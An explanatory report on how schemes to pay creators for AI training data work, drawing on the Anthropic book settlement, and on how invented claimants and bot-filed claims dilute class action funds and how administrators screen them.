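# Paying Creators for AI Training Data: Fraud, Intermediaries and the Design of Compensation Schemes

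## What a scheme for paying creators consists of

Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Some copyright owners have sued, others have signed licences, and AI companies have begun to pay. In the largest copyright class action settlement on record, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

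A compensation scheme is any arrangement, standing or one-off, that collects money for the use of works in AI training and pays it to rightsholders, meaning the people and companies that own all or part of the copyright. Whether developers owe anything for training itself is contested. The judge in the Anthropic case ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He left the question of the pirated copies for trial, and the parties settled before the trial began, according to the *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In its May 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to. So some schemes compensate for past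 conduct, as the Anthropic settlement does, and others sell permission for future use.

### The parts every scheme shares

Every scheme starts with a pool of money. A defendant may pay into it once, under a settlement, or licensees may pay into it each year.

Someone then has to decide which works qualify. In the Anthropic case, lawyers drew up a closed Works List, and there is no payment for a book that is not on it. A scheme can instead use a general description, such as every photograph published in a given period. The operator then doesn't have to list every work, but disputes over what qualifies have to be settled claim by claim.

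Once the operator has identified a work, it must also find out who owns it. Copyright arises as soon as an author sets a work down, without registration, so no complete register of owners exists. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, told the Copyright Office that most copyrighted material on the web has no easily identifiable rightsholder. Rightsholders are easier to identify for books, though the author and publisher often both hold rights in the same book. The scheme therefore needs a way to find owners and a standard of proof for those who come forward. The proof required can range from a few clicks on a website, to a declaration under penalty of perjury, to a copy of the publishing contract.

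A payment rule sets the amount paid for each accepted claim. The simplest is pro rata payment, which divides a fixed fund equally or proportionally among all accepted claims. Other rules base the amount on how often a licensee used the work, or on an estimate of how much the work affected the model.

Finally, a scheme needs an operator and a way to settle disputes. In a settlement, the operator is the settlement administrator, a firm that sends notices, checks claims and pays the money. In licensing, it is usually a collecting society, which licenses many owners' works together and distributes the fees. When two owners of the same book disagree in the Anthropic settlement, the administrator first tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, the dispute goes to a special master, a neutral person appointed by the judge, whose decision cannot be appealed.

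### Four families of scheme

In a class action settlement, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the defendant pays to end the whole group's claims. The settlement binds everyone in the defined group who does not opt out. Those who opt out give up the payment but keep the right to sue. This kind of scheme begins with an accusation, and the payment is mostly for what the defendant has already done.

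Under a collective licence, many owners authorise a collecting society to bargain for all of them, as ASCAP does in the United States for public performances of songs. One negotiation replaces thousands, but the society can license only its members' works, and American owners who bargain together over price risk an antitrust claim. Some European countries use extended collective licences to cover non-members too. A society that represents a substantial number of owners in a class of works can license the entire class, except for works whose owners opt out. According to the Copyright Office, the society and the users still negotiate the price.

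An opt-in registry or marketplace reverses that default. Owners list their works, set terms or accept the platform's, and earn money only if a developer buys. Such licensors, including the company Created by Humans, advertise material that is new, curated and clean. Because these platforms rely on owners to list their own works, an impostor may register a book before its author has heard of the platform.

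A statutory fund rests on legislation that sets a payment for use, whether or not each owner consents. US law calls such arrangements compulsory licences, and Congress has created them for cable television and recordings of songs, among other uses. They remove the need to negotiate with every owner but require regulations and rate-setting proceedings that can take years. The Copyright Office found little support for a compulsory licence for AI training. Creators objected to losing control over use and price, while technology companies argued that training needs no licence and that nobody could find most of the owners. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a looser version, a bill that would require AI companies to compensate rightsholders but leave the amount to negotiation. The Copyright Office preferred to let licensing markets develop and to consider extended collective licences where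 markets cannot work, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025).

For most creators, the schemes differ mainly in what happens if they do nothing. Authors who don't list their work on a marketplace earn nothing but keep all their rights. In a class action settlement, an author who doesn't respond loses the right to sue and usually gets no money unless a co-owner claims. Under an extended licence or a statutory fund, developers may use the work anyway, and the author's share goes unpaid until someone finds them.

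### How a class action settlement runs

A judge first decides whether a class action suits the dispute. The group must be too large for everyone to join by name, its members must share questions of law or fact, and the people who sue must have typical claims and protect the others fairly. If the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the dispute. The judge then certifies the class, defining who is in it, and appoints its lawyers, known as class counsel. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, notes that most cases settle well before trial and even before certification, so members typically hear of the lawsuit and the settlement in the same message.

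The lawyers ask the judge for preliminary approval of their deal. Under the same California court's *Procedural Guidance for Class Action Settlements*, they should by then have sought competing bids from administrators, estimated how many class members will claim, and justified any terms that could return money to the defendant, which the appeals court there disfavours. If the judge is satisfied, the administrator notifies class members by post or email where it has their addresses and through advertisements where it does not.

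Members can then file a claim, opt out, object or do nothing. Objecting means staying in the settlement and telling the judge why it should be rejected. The judge can approve or reject the settlement but cannot rewrite it. The guidance calls for at least 35 days in which to opt out or object, and for notices that clearly explain the consequences of opting out. Across the 149 consumer settlements that FTC staff studied, only 0.01% of the people who received a notice opted out and 0.0003% objected.

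After a hearing, the judge decides whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". In the Anthropic case, the court gave written preliminary approval in October 2025, the opt-out period closed on 9 February 2026, and the hearing took place on 14 May. On 20 July, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín issued the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), overruling every objection. The administrator cannot pay anyone until the time to appeal has run out or the courts have resolved any appeals. After the money has been paid out, the lawyers must file a report on who claimed, what they received and what the process cost.

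### Fixed funds and per-claim deals

In a fixed fund, also called a common fund, the defendant pays a set sum and the accepted claimants divide it. In a per-claim deal, the defendant promises an amount to each valid claimant, so its total payment grows with the number of claims. The usual legal term, "claims-made", is ambiguous. Some lawyers contrast it with a common fund, while FTC staff apply it to any settlement that requires a claim form, which can include a fixed fund.

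If a fixed fund has $1 million left after costs and 1,000 honest claimants file, each receives $1,000. If 250 false claims are also accepted, each claimant receives $800, and the false claimants take $200,000 from the honest ones. In general, with a fund *F*, *h* honest claims and *f* false ones, each honest claimant receives *F*/(*h* + *f*) instead of *F*/*h*. If the settlement instead pays $1,000 per claim, the honest claimants still receive $1,000 each and the defendant pays an extra $250,000. The law firm Foley & Lardner also distinguishes between fraud that harms other claimants and fraud that harms the defendant in *A Trap for the Unwary* (2024).

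Anthropic's fund is fixed in size but pays per book. Each listed book with a valid claim earns an equal share, which its owners divide. If a book's real owners have also claimed, a false claim on it takes money only from them. If nobody else has claimed the book, a false claim adds one more share to some 440,000 and reduces the payment for every other book by less than a cent. The book's real owner may never notice, and the other owners lose too little to investigate.

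A per-claim deal gives the defendant a strong reason to look for fraud, but also to discourage honest claims. Cabraser and Pincus (2015) argue this point from opposite sides in *Claims-Made Class-Action Settlements*. Andrew Pincus, who defends companies, accepts that a defendant gains whenever a claims process lowers the total payout, and says that such processes are often "burdensome by design". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, in *Settlement Insurance Shows Need for Court Skepticism in Class Actions*, describes a defendant that considered a $15 million fixed fund but chose a per-claim structure, which cost it $7.5 million. This is a single case reported by a critic of class actions, but the saving explains why a defendant would choose to pay per claim.

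Elizabeth Cabraser, whose firm later represented the authors suing Anthropic, gives the Masonite settlement over defective house siding as a counter-example. Nobody knew how many houses had the siding, so no one could sensibly fix a total. The company agreed to uncapped payments, adjusters visited homes to assess the damage, and owners received more than $1.2 billion. The lawyers earned a base fee plus 15% of what claimants received, paid in addition to the claimants' money, so they had a strong incentive to keep claims coming in.

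Licensing schemes also either divide a fixed fund or pay per sale. A collecting society that shares out a year's fees is a fixed fund, so a false claim reduces what its other members receive. On a marketplace that pays per sale, the buyer bears the loss because they have paid someone who had no right to sell.

### Three ways a scheme fails creators

Money can go to people with no right to it. Foley & Lardner cite a Wisconsin settlement that drew more than 780,000 claims from a class of at most about 18,000 people, and a settlement over an eyelash serum in which the administrator accepted just under 200,000 of 6.5 million claims. The rejected claims include honest mistakes as well as fraud. Both examples involve claims that someone caught or at least noticed, but creators lose money to the ones that get through, and nobody has a count of those.

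Intermediaries can take too much. They include everyone who takes a share of the money between the pool and the rightsholder, such as class counsel, administrators, collecting societies, third-party filers, which file claims for others for a fee, and claim buyers, which pay cash now for the right to a later payment. Pincus recounts a settlement with the retailer RadioShack in which about 83,000 of perhaps 16 million customers claimed a $10 coupon. The appeals court valued the coupons at no more than 60% of their face value, so the class would have received at most about $500,000, while its lawyers would have received about $1 million. The court reversed the approval of the settlement.

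The money may also go unclaimed. In the settlements that FTC staff studied, the median claim rate was 9%, and the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%. In the Anthropic settlement, claims covered 91.3% of listed books by April 2026. The rates are not quite comparable, because the FTC staff counted people and the Anthropic figure counts books, each of which needs a claim from only one owner. The Anthropic settlement also gave owners more reason to claim, since it offered about $3,000 a book before costs, while half of the settlements in the FTC study offered a typical claimant less than $69.

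Fixing one problem can make another worse. Filers bring in owners who would otherwise never have claimed, but they take part of those owners' money. Stricter proof rules keep out impostors but may also deter honest owners, although FTC staff found no statistically significant link between documentation requirements and claim rates in their sample.

### When an intermediary is predatory

An intermediary can legitimately take a share of a payment. For example, someone who finds a dead novelist's out-of-print books on a list, traces the heirs and files a claim for them has earned a fee. Whether an intermediary is predatory depends on whether it deceives claimants, how much it charges and whether they consent.

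Deception means misleading clients about something that would have changed their decision. A company might pose as the court's agent, invent a deadline, or hide the fact that clients can file a claim without its help. In the Anthropic settlement, the administrator helps any class member with the claim form and members need no lawyer of their own, so a company that implies otherwise when selling its filing services deceives its clients.

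The fee should be in some proportion to the work and the risk. The judge used a usable method to set the class lawyers' fee in the Anthropic approval order. The lawyers asked for 12.5% of the fund, or $187.5 million. She multiplied the hours they had reasonably worked by reasonable hourly rates, which gives what US courts call the lodestar, and got about $27.1 million. The request was 6.92 times that sum, which she judged a windfall. She awarded 3.75 times the lodestar, about $101.6 million or 6.8% of the fund, to reward the result, the quality and difficulty of the work, and the risk of earning nothing.

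The same calculation works for a filer. If a company charges 30% of an author's half of a $3,000 payment, it receives $450 for a form that needs no supporting documents if every owner accepts the standard split. The company also takes little risk, because the fund already exists. The same 30% might be fair for tracing rights in hundreds of old titles through estates and merged publishers, so the percentage alone does not determine whether a fee is fair.

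A client must also have chosen knowingly. When FTC staff showed people emailed settlement notices, 49.3% understood what the email was about after reading it and 40.5% understood how to get their money. The participants came from a volunteer internet panel, so the exact figures may not carry over to authors, but a signature is weak evidence of understanding. It is more useful to check whether the client knew, before signing, what they would have received without the company, what they were giving up, and the price. This matters most when the step is hard to undo, as with selling a claim or opting out. In the Anthropic settlement, one owner's opt-out removes the book for all its owners, so a recruiter who persuades an author to opt out also decides for a publisher who may never have heard of the firm.

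A practice is predatory if it deceives the client or relies on a choice the client did not knowingly make. A disproportionate fee alone is not quite enough, because a publisher with its own lawyers may knowingly overpay for convenience. But when many individual authors pay such fees, they most likely did not know about the alternative, and the company should have to show that they did.

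## Who is owed money: the list of works and owners

Before anyone can call a claim false, a scheme's designers have to decide which works it pays for and who owns them. The Anthropic settlement covers a closed list of 482,460 books, set in advance, so its claims process only has to establish who owns them.

### Which books are on the list

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The class consists of the people and companies that own the right to reproduce any book in those downloads that meets three conditions. The book must have an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number. It must have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication. The registration must also have come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. A 2015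 novel with an ISBN qualifies if it was registered in 2016 but not if it was registered in 2021.

These conditions reflect the needs of the lawsuit, not a view about which authors deserve money. Judge William Alsup, who first handled the case, reviewed them in *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). An ISBN or ASIN lets lawyers match a downloaded file to a registration. When an owner registers a work within five years of publication, US law presumes that the facts on the certificate are true. Prompt registration also lets the owner seek statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, which a court can award without proof of loss. Because of these limits, every class member could rely on the same kinds of evidence, which made a single case over nearly half a million books workable.

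Anthropic handed over about 7 million files, according to *Search Tips*, a page on the official website of the Anthropic copyright settlement. The authors' lawyers and their experts compared the files with Copyright Office records and ISBN databases, and checked many titles by hand. The finished list has about 7% as many entries as there were files, but several files can hold the same book, so the share of books left out is smaller than the roughly 93% this would suggest.

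Alsup had required the list before there was any settlement, both for contacting owners and as evidence at trial. If a qualifying book had been left off the list, it would have been unclear later whether its owner had given up the right to sue, so he added a sentence to the class definition limiting the class to listed works. At his suggestion, both sides also agreed, for the settlement only, that every listed book meets the conditions, so a claimant has to prove only ownership.

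### From books to owners

The legal owner of a book holds the exclusive right to publish and reproduce it, and is often the publisher. A beneficial owner, usually the author, has handed that right over in return for royalties. Both belong to the settlement class. Ownership is determined as of the date of the download, according to *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) from the Authors Guild, a professional body for American writers. The Guild gives 10 August 2022 as the later of the two download dates. A publisher that held the rights then may have a valid claim even if the rights have since returned to the author.

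To find these people, the settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, used Copyright Office records and data from Bowker, a company that supplies ISBN data. The Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America, the Authors' Registry and more than 170 publishers sent contact details, and JND filled gaps using Amazon and web searches. It then wrote to 594,945 potential owners, who together were linked to all but 86 of the listed books. The notice did not come back as undeliverable for 506,194 of them, who account for 99.5% of the books, according to the final approval order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

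That percentage counts books, and a book counts as reached if a notice got through to any one of its possible owners. Notices to some 89,000 potential owners, about 15% of the total, came back undelivered. Owners who aren't reached can miss the deadline for opting out, as two co-authors, an aunt and her nephew, did. He told the court that he had never received a notice. She lives in Mexico, reads Spanish and heard of the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, the day after the deadline. The judge accepted both of their late requests to leave the settlement.

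The search for owners continued during the claims process, when claimants had to give any contact details they had for their co-owners. Under the court-approved notice, the administrator tells known owners when someone else claims their book. A co-owner who never files can still receive a cheque if another claimant names them. If nobody can find an owner, that owner forfeits the money and still loses the right to sue.

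### Claims and payments

By 19 March 2026, eleven days before the claims deadline, owners had claimed just over 54% of the listed books. The class lawyers reported this figure in Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) and said they expected claims from some of the largest owners. By 16 April, owners had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3%. The rise of about 180,000 books in four weeks probably came more from publishers filing for whole catalogues than from individual authors filing late. A scheme for photographers or bloggers, who have no such publishers to file for them, is unlikely to reach a similar rate.

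By September, after the court's final approval, Anthropic had deposited $1.05 billion, and the money had earned nearly $25 million in interest, according to a filing by the class lawyers reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026). According to the same filing, the first payment was about $2,203.56 per book after lawyers' fees, awards to the named plaintiffs and expenses. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website describes this instalment as about 70% of the total award. It began reaching authors in the week of 23 November, according to *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (Entangled Text, 2026), a report on a writing-software company's news page.

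The number of books the administrator has paid for is less certain. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) gives "nearly 450,000" for the first round, all with undisputed ownership. But the administrator held back payment for every book whose owners disagreed, so the number paid for should be lower than the 440,490 claimed. Faisal's figure is probably the number claimed. The payment of $2,203.56 per book also supports this, because multiplying it by 440,490 gives about $971 million, close to the deposits and interest minus the lawyers' fee. The class lawyers therefore seem to have divided the money among all claimed books, leaving a share in the fund for each disputed one.

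Anthropic's last $450 million was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of a large enough financing if that came first. Its stock market listing in November 2026 brought the date forward, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Dividing the $450 million among the same books would add about $1,000 each, before interest and any remaining costs.

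### How owners share a payment

Every book earns the same amount because, as Alsup put it, Anthropic had "pirated works alike". For most books, the claim form by default splits the money equally between author and publisher, with co-authors sharing the author's half equally. Alsup allowed this default because most publishing contracts would probably lead to an even split, and because any claimant can ask for a different share and submit a contract to support it. An even split of the first instalment gives each side $1,101.78.

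Textbooks and other works from educational publishers have no default split because their contracts vary too much. According to the Authors Guild, many of these contracts transfer the whole copyright to the publisher and do not mention money from infringement cases. Many educational publishers therefore argue that the ordinary royalty rate applies. If the contract gives the author a 10% royalty, the publisher claims 90% of the award, and the author would get about $220 from the first instalment. Authors can dispute this, but the administrator pays nobody for the book until the owners agree or the special master decides. Similar disputes have arisen over ordinary books when rights had reverted to the author or publishers had made mistaken claims.

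Some books have a single owner, who may claim the full payment. These owners include self-published authors, authors whose rights returned to them before the downloads, and publishers that commissioned a book as a work for hire, which means the company owned the copyright from the start. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 listed books as works for hire and could have kept roughly $3,000 for each. According to Entangled Text, it is passing the money on to the writers. They had no claim of their own because the list and the class definition follow legal ownership, not authorship.

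The rule that one owner's opt-out removes the book for everyone suits a settlement that pays for and releases claims book by book, but it gives every co-owner a veto. As some protection, the court required the administrator to tell known co-owners of any opt-out, and let an owner who had left bring the book back until 9 March 2026. Alsup also had a warning added to the notice against demanding money for bringing a book back, and said any such demands would go to the court. There were 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 books, or just under 0.4% of the list. The number of opt-outs was about 0.07% of the number of people whose notices arrived, several times the 0.01% that FTC staff found in consumer settlements. Some of the owners who opted out had help from companies that recruited opt-outs.

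### Why an invented claimant has nothing to claim

A closed list of works and owners rules out the easiest kind of fraud, in which someone who is owed nothing files a claim under an invented name for an invented loss. The argument for this rests on a few premises, some weaker than others.

The fund pays only for listed books, as the class definition requires. Judge Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, denied every request to add a title.

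Nobody can add a book to the list by filing a claim, because the lawyers built it from Anthropic's own files and existing registrations. Anthropic's last download was in August 2022, so even a book published that month had to be registered by November. The parties announced the settlement almost three years later, when it was too late to write a book that would qualify. This safeguard works for a one-off payment for past conduct. A licence that pays every year has to admit new works, and people can produce works just to be listed once they know that a listing brings money.

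The Anthropic settlement makes one payment for each listed book, however many people claim it, and the number of books claimed cannot exceed the length of the list. If ten strangers claim the same novel, they compete for one payment, and each claim draws attention to the others. In the Wisconsin settlement that Foley & Lardner described, by contrast, claims outnumbered possible class members by more than 40 to one.

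A false claimant therefore cannot invent a loss and must pose as the owner of a particular, real book, which is harder to do unnoticed. The book's registration names someone, the administrator usually has an address for at least one owner, and known owners hear about other people's claims to the same book.

The argument is weaker for books whose owners are not watching for claims. Rights pass to heirs, companies and new publishers, so the administrator cannot reject a claim merely because the claimant's name is not on the original registration. A claimant who accepts the default split sends no documents. By mid-April, about 40,000 listed books had neither a claim nor an opt-out. At $3,000 each, successful false claims on all of them would have collected about $120 million. The safest target for a false claim would be an out-of-print book whose author has died and whose publisher has closed.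 The high claim rate does not show how often false claims were made, because a book counts as claimed whoever filed the form.

### What the list leaves out

Books without a timely US registration get nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded them. The author may not be to blame for a missing registration. The *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, quotes an author whose first publisher failed to register three of their books. The author estimates that this cost them $4,500. The same publisher takes half of the payment for the two books it did register.

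The rule also excludes many foreign works. A publisher that sells only in Italy has little reason to register its books with the US Copyright Office. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton, were among those who asked the court to widen the class or the list.

Martínez-Olguín rejected all of these requests. She held that people outside the class have no standing to object to its settlement. The registration rules let the whole class use the same evidence and seek statutory damages. Most importantly, owners of unlisted books keep their right to sue Anthropic, even over a book that met every condition but that the lawyers missed.

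Owners of books missing from the list keep their right to sue, which is much fairer to them than releasing their claims without payment. How much that right is worth depends on why the book is missing. The owner of a properly registered book can still seek statutory damages. The owner of an unregistered book generally has to prove an actual loss, which may be no more than the price of a copy, and a lawsuit would cost far more than that. For most of these owners, the right to sue has little practical value unless they can join a larger case. Faisal reports that in late November another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

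Authors who registered several books together have a different complaint. Works are counted by copyright registration number, so books that share a number count as one work. This avoids paying three times for a novel that has separate ISBNs for its hardback, paperback and e-book. But AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, a volunteer-style reference site and so a weak source, describes an objection citing more than 40 books counted as a single work. Forty books sharing one $3,000 payment would earn $75 each. The judge answered this together with the complaints about unregistered books, on the ground that only listed works are in the class. That answer fits this complaint less well, because the shared number is on the list. The order does not explain whether the entry covers all 40 books, in which case their author has given up 40 claims for one payment, or only one book, in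 which case the other 39 claims survive.

Much of this drawback is avoidable, because any records older than the scheme can protect against invented books, not only US registrations. A scheme that is not settling an American lawsuit could build its list from any dated catalogue, such as a national library's, and so include the Italian publishers without admitting books written for the money. It would lack the name that a registration records, so it would need another way to check who owns each work. It would also need to know which works the developer had copied, and Anthropic handed over its files only after authors had sued.

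## Invented claimants

The closed list in the Anthropic settlement leaves little room for invented claimants. Many consumer settlements have no such list. A defendant that sold its product through shops may not know who bought it, so the administrator posts a claim form online and largely takes claimants' word that they are customers. A creator scheme that accepted anyone who said they had posted photographs online would face the same problem.

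### Why small payments became worth stealing

For decades, observers of class actions complained that few people filed claims, so courts and lawyers made filing easier. People can now often file online, and fewer forms ask for receipts or a signature under penalty of perjury, according to Class Defense Blog, which is written by lawyers who represent defendants. *Attack of the Bots* (Chiodo, 2024) explains that this once seemed safe because few people would bother to commit fraud for $5. Bots, programs that fill in forms automatically, changed that by letting one person file the same $5 claim tens of thousands of times.

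False claims are profitable when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the administrator accepts a claim, *v* is the payment and *c* is the cost of filing. If a paper form costs $2 in time and postage, false $5 claims are profitable only if more than 40% succeed. If a bot can file for one cent, the threshold falls to one in 500. False claims can therefore be profitable even when the administrator rejects nearly all of them.

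Digital payments made the money easier to collect because some need only an email address, while a cheque has to reach a postal address and go into an account. A senior executive at a Canadian administrator told Chiodo that digital payments worked "like gasoline on a bonfire". In one low-value case that required no proof, more than 10 million users tried to reach the administrator's website in a day, equal to about a quarter of Canada's population.

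Settlements are also easy to find, since several websites list them for honest consumers. On 27 October 2026, one of these sites, Class Action Hero, listed 282 open settlements, 31 of which required no proof.

### How one person becomes hundreds of claimants

Prosecutors in a US criminal case have described the method in unusual detail. In July 2026, they announced federal charges against a man from Greece, New York, who has not been convicted. In *Greece man arrested, charged with stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York accuses him of receiving about 27,052 payments from 107 settlements between January 2022 and December 2025. The payments totaled about $1.3 million, an average of about $48 each.

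*Crypto losses preceded Greece man's alleged $1.3 million fraud scheme* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that the accused man told FBI agents he found settlements on listing websites and used a name generator to create claimants. He bought fake identity documents on the dark web and paid someone in Colombia $600 a month to file the claims through a proxy, a relay that hides where an internet connection comes from. He said administrators had denied many of the claims. If he paid the filer for all four years, he spent $28,800, about $1 for each payment he received.

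Claims Journal's *After Losing Job and Crypto, Man Falsely Claimed $1.3M* (2026) gives details of individual settlements. Vimeo, a video company, paid $2.25 million to settle a privacy case brought by Illinois residents. The man lived in New York, but investigators say he received 437 payments from that fund, worth more than $43,000, or almost 2% of the money.

A settlement over diesel cars required more evidence, including vehicle identification numbers. He allegedly submitted at least five forged driving licences and received only nine payments, but they averaged about $3,000. The document requirement probably reduced the number of false claims he could make, but it did not stop him. The Anthropic settlement also pays about $3,000 per book, so forging a document would be worth the effort there too.

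Small-scale fraud can be done without bots. In June 2026 a Tennessee man received an 11-year sentence after pleading guilty to 25 counts of mail fraud. He had filed hundreds of claims, mostly in the names of former Major League Baseball players, and collected the mail from 13 post office boxes. He admitted trying to obtain more than $250,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Tennessee Man Sentenced To 11 Years for Mail Fraud Scheme* (2026). He was already under court supervision after an earlier fraud sentence, which may help explain the length of this one.

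### Settlements flooded with claims

*Opperman v. Kong Technologies* shows an early and clumsy attempt to invent claimants. Several app makers agreed to pay $5.3 million to settle allegations that their apps had copied users' contacts. Foley & Lardner noted that nearly 5,500 claims came from one IP address and nearly 1,000 gave the address of one single-family house. ABA Journal's *Federal judge wants nearly 6,000 potentially fraudulent claims in app settlement* reports that the administrator had emailed a unique claim number to each potential claimant and found 5,924 suspect claims without one. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that these could have taken $400,000, or 7.5% of the settlement. The *Order of Referral to United States Attorney* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the matter to prosecutors. Foley & Lardner present the case as evidence of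 AI and bots, but the court filing they cite dates from November 2017, so a simple script is the likelier explanation.

Artsana, which makes children's car seats, agreed in a settlement to pay buyers of its KidFit booster seats, and those without a receipt could get $25 per seat. The settlement stalled in December 2023 because people had filed millions more claims than the number of seats the company had ever sold, according to Class Defense Blog. The parties later revived the settlement, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave it final approval after a hearing in April 2025.

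In the settlements over Juul e-cigarettes, worth about $300 million in total, the administrator received more than 6 million claims in a first round and 8,104,614 in a second. When the court approved the second deal in March 2024, the administrator was still checking claims and estimated that around 2 million were valid, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Approval of the Altria Settlement* (2024). *Juul $300 Million Settlement Second Payment* (Levine, 2026) reports that the first distribution had 843,451 claimants, about 6% of the claims filed and less than half the earlier estimate. Some of the rejected claims were duplicates, which an honest person can file by accident, so the other 94% should not all count as fraud.

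### How much false claims dilute a payment

The settlement with Grande Cosmetics, the eyelash serum company, is the best case for working out what false claims cost honest claimants, because the fund was fixed and the claim counts are public. The company paid $6.25 million, and customers could claim without a receipt. Open Class Actions' *The Grande Cosmetics class action lawsuit is paying people out* advertised an estimated payment of $150. By the deadline, the administrator had received 6,526,866 claims.

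If the administrator had paid every claim equally, each claimant would have received 96 cents. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Approval Order and Judgment* (2024) counted 120,232 valid claims, which works out at about $52 each before lawyers' fees and other costs. Foley & Lardner's count of just under 200,000 would give about $31 each, and a count of about 110,000 that circulated in the press would give $57. The court's count is the best of the three because the judge relied on it when she approved the settlement. Open Class Actions reports that claimants received about $27 each, which would total roughly $3.2 million. Fees and costs could account for the rest of the settlement.

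Keeping the payment near $52 required almost perfect screening, because there were about 6.4 million invalid claims, or 53 for every valid one. The table shows what each valid claimant would have received, before costs, if the administrator had accepted some of the invalid claims.

| Invalid claims accepted | Payment per valid claim | Share of fund lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $52 | 0% |
| 1% | $34 | 35% |
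| 2% | $25 | 52% |
| 5% | $14 | 73% |
| All | $0.96 | 98% |

In this settlement, which drew 53 invalid claims for every valid one, a screen that caught 98% of the invalid claims would still have lost more than half the money to the rest. In general, if there are *R* invalid claims for every valid one, the payment halves once the administrator accepts 1/*R* of the invalid claims, which is 1.9% here. With one false claim for every ten honest ones, honest claimants would lose only 9% of their money even if nobody checked anything. A rule that prevents most false claims from being filed therefore matters more than a better way of sorting them afterwards.

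### What the fraud statistics measure

The most quoted figure in this field comes from Digital Disbursements, which sends out settlement payments, and its owner, Western Alliance Bank. The bank's *Class Action and Mass Tort Settlements See 19,000% Explosion* (2024) put the number of claims with "significant indicia of fraud", or warning signs, at more than 80 million in 2023. The figures below come from Digital Disbursements' *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025). The company's screening tool, which blocks claims before submission, started in June 2023.

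| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with significant warning signs | 421,584 | 1,970,381 | 80,879,604 | 48,348,541 |
| Claims sharing a payment destination | 1,135,180 | 8,890,269 | 42,035,674 | 19,601,545 |
| Attempts blocked before submission | none | none | 26,048,580 | 723,251,909 |
| Settlements won, with digital payments | 80 | 175 | 323 | 558 |

Suspect claims grew 192-fold between 2021 and 2023. Some of that growth reflects the company's expansion, since it won four times as many settlements in 2023 as in 2021, but suspect claims per settlement still rose about 48-fold.

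The total also depends on which warning signs count as "significant". In 2021 and 2022, far more claims shared a payment destination, such as a bank account or postal address, with another claim than had "significant" warning signs. The company evidently did not treat a shared destination as significant by itself, which is reasonable because some settlements allow several claims per household. Claims with shared destinations grew 37-fold from 2021 to 2023, a fifth of the headline increase.

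The apparent fall in 2024 is even harder to interpret, because the 40% drop in suspect claims covers only those that got past the new filter. Adding the blocked attempts gives 107 million in 2023 and 772 million in 2024, a sevenfold increase. Western Alliance Bank's *Fraudulent Settlement Claims Decline for the First Time* (2025) merges the two numbers, describing 723 million averted claims as "a decline of more than 40%". The 723 million blocked attempts also probably include retries of the same claim, since a bot can try again as soon as the filter refuses it. Digital Disbursements and its partner ClaimScore, which sells software for scoring claims, told American Banker that they had stopped more than 800 million claims in 2024 and saved over $100 million. That is about 12 cents a claim, so by the sellers' own estimate most of these attempts would have earned almost nothing.

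Others have treated claims with warning signs as proven fraud. The law firm Jones Day, in *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk*, wrote that a claims administrator received 80 million "fraudulent claims" in 2023. The figure came from Digital Disbursements, a payment company, which had counted claims with warning signs.

*Class action fraud* (2025), from Tremendous, another payout company, found that 22.8% of claims in the company's 2024 and 2025 payouts were at high or medium risk of fraud, with about $9.4 million potentially affected. Converting that share into a fraud rate requires knowing how often flagged claims are false. If nine in ten high-risk claims and one in ten medium-risk claims were false, for example, the fraud rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, depending on how many of the flagged claims were high-risk.

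These companies sell screening, so they have a reason to stress the problem, and so do defence lawyers. Class Defense Blog uses it to argue that courts should demand more proof and certify fewer class actions. Comparing the number of claims with the number of possible claimants gives better evidence. In the Wisconsin case that Foley & Lardner described, claims outnumbered possible class members by more than 760,000, so at least that many had to be invalid. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's software, but it can't identify which claims were false or why people filed them. There is strong evidence that open settlements that require little proof attract huge numbers of invalid claims, but much weaker evidence about how much money false claimants receive.

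### Screening methods and their errors

Most screening looks for clusters, meaning claims that share something that different people's claims should not, such as an IP address, device or payment account. In *Opperman*, the IP address alone linked most of the suspect claims. Proxies defeat the IP check, and it can also flag honest people who share a connection at a university or office.

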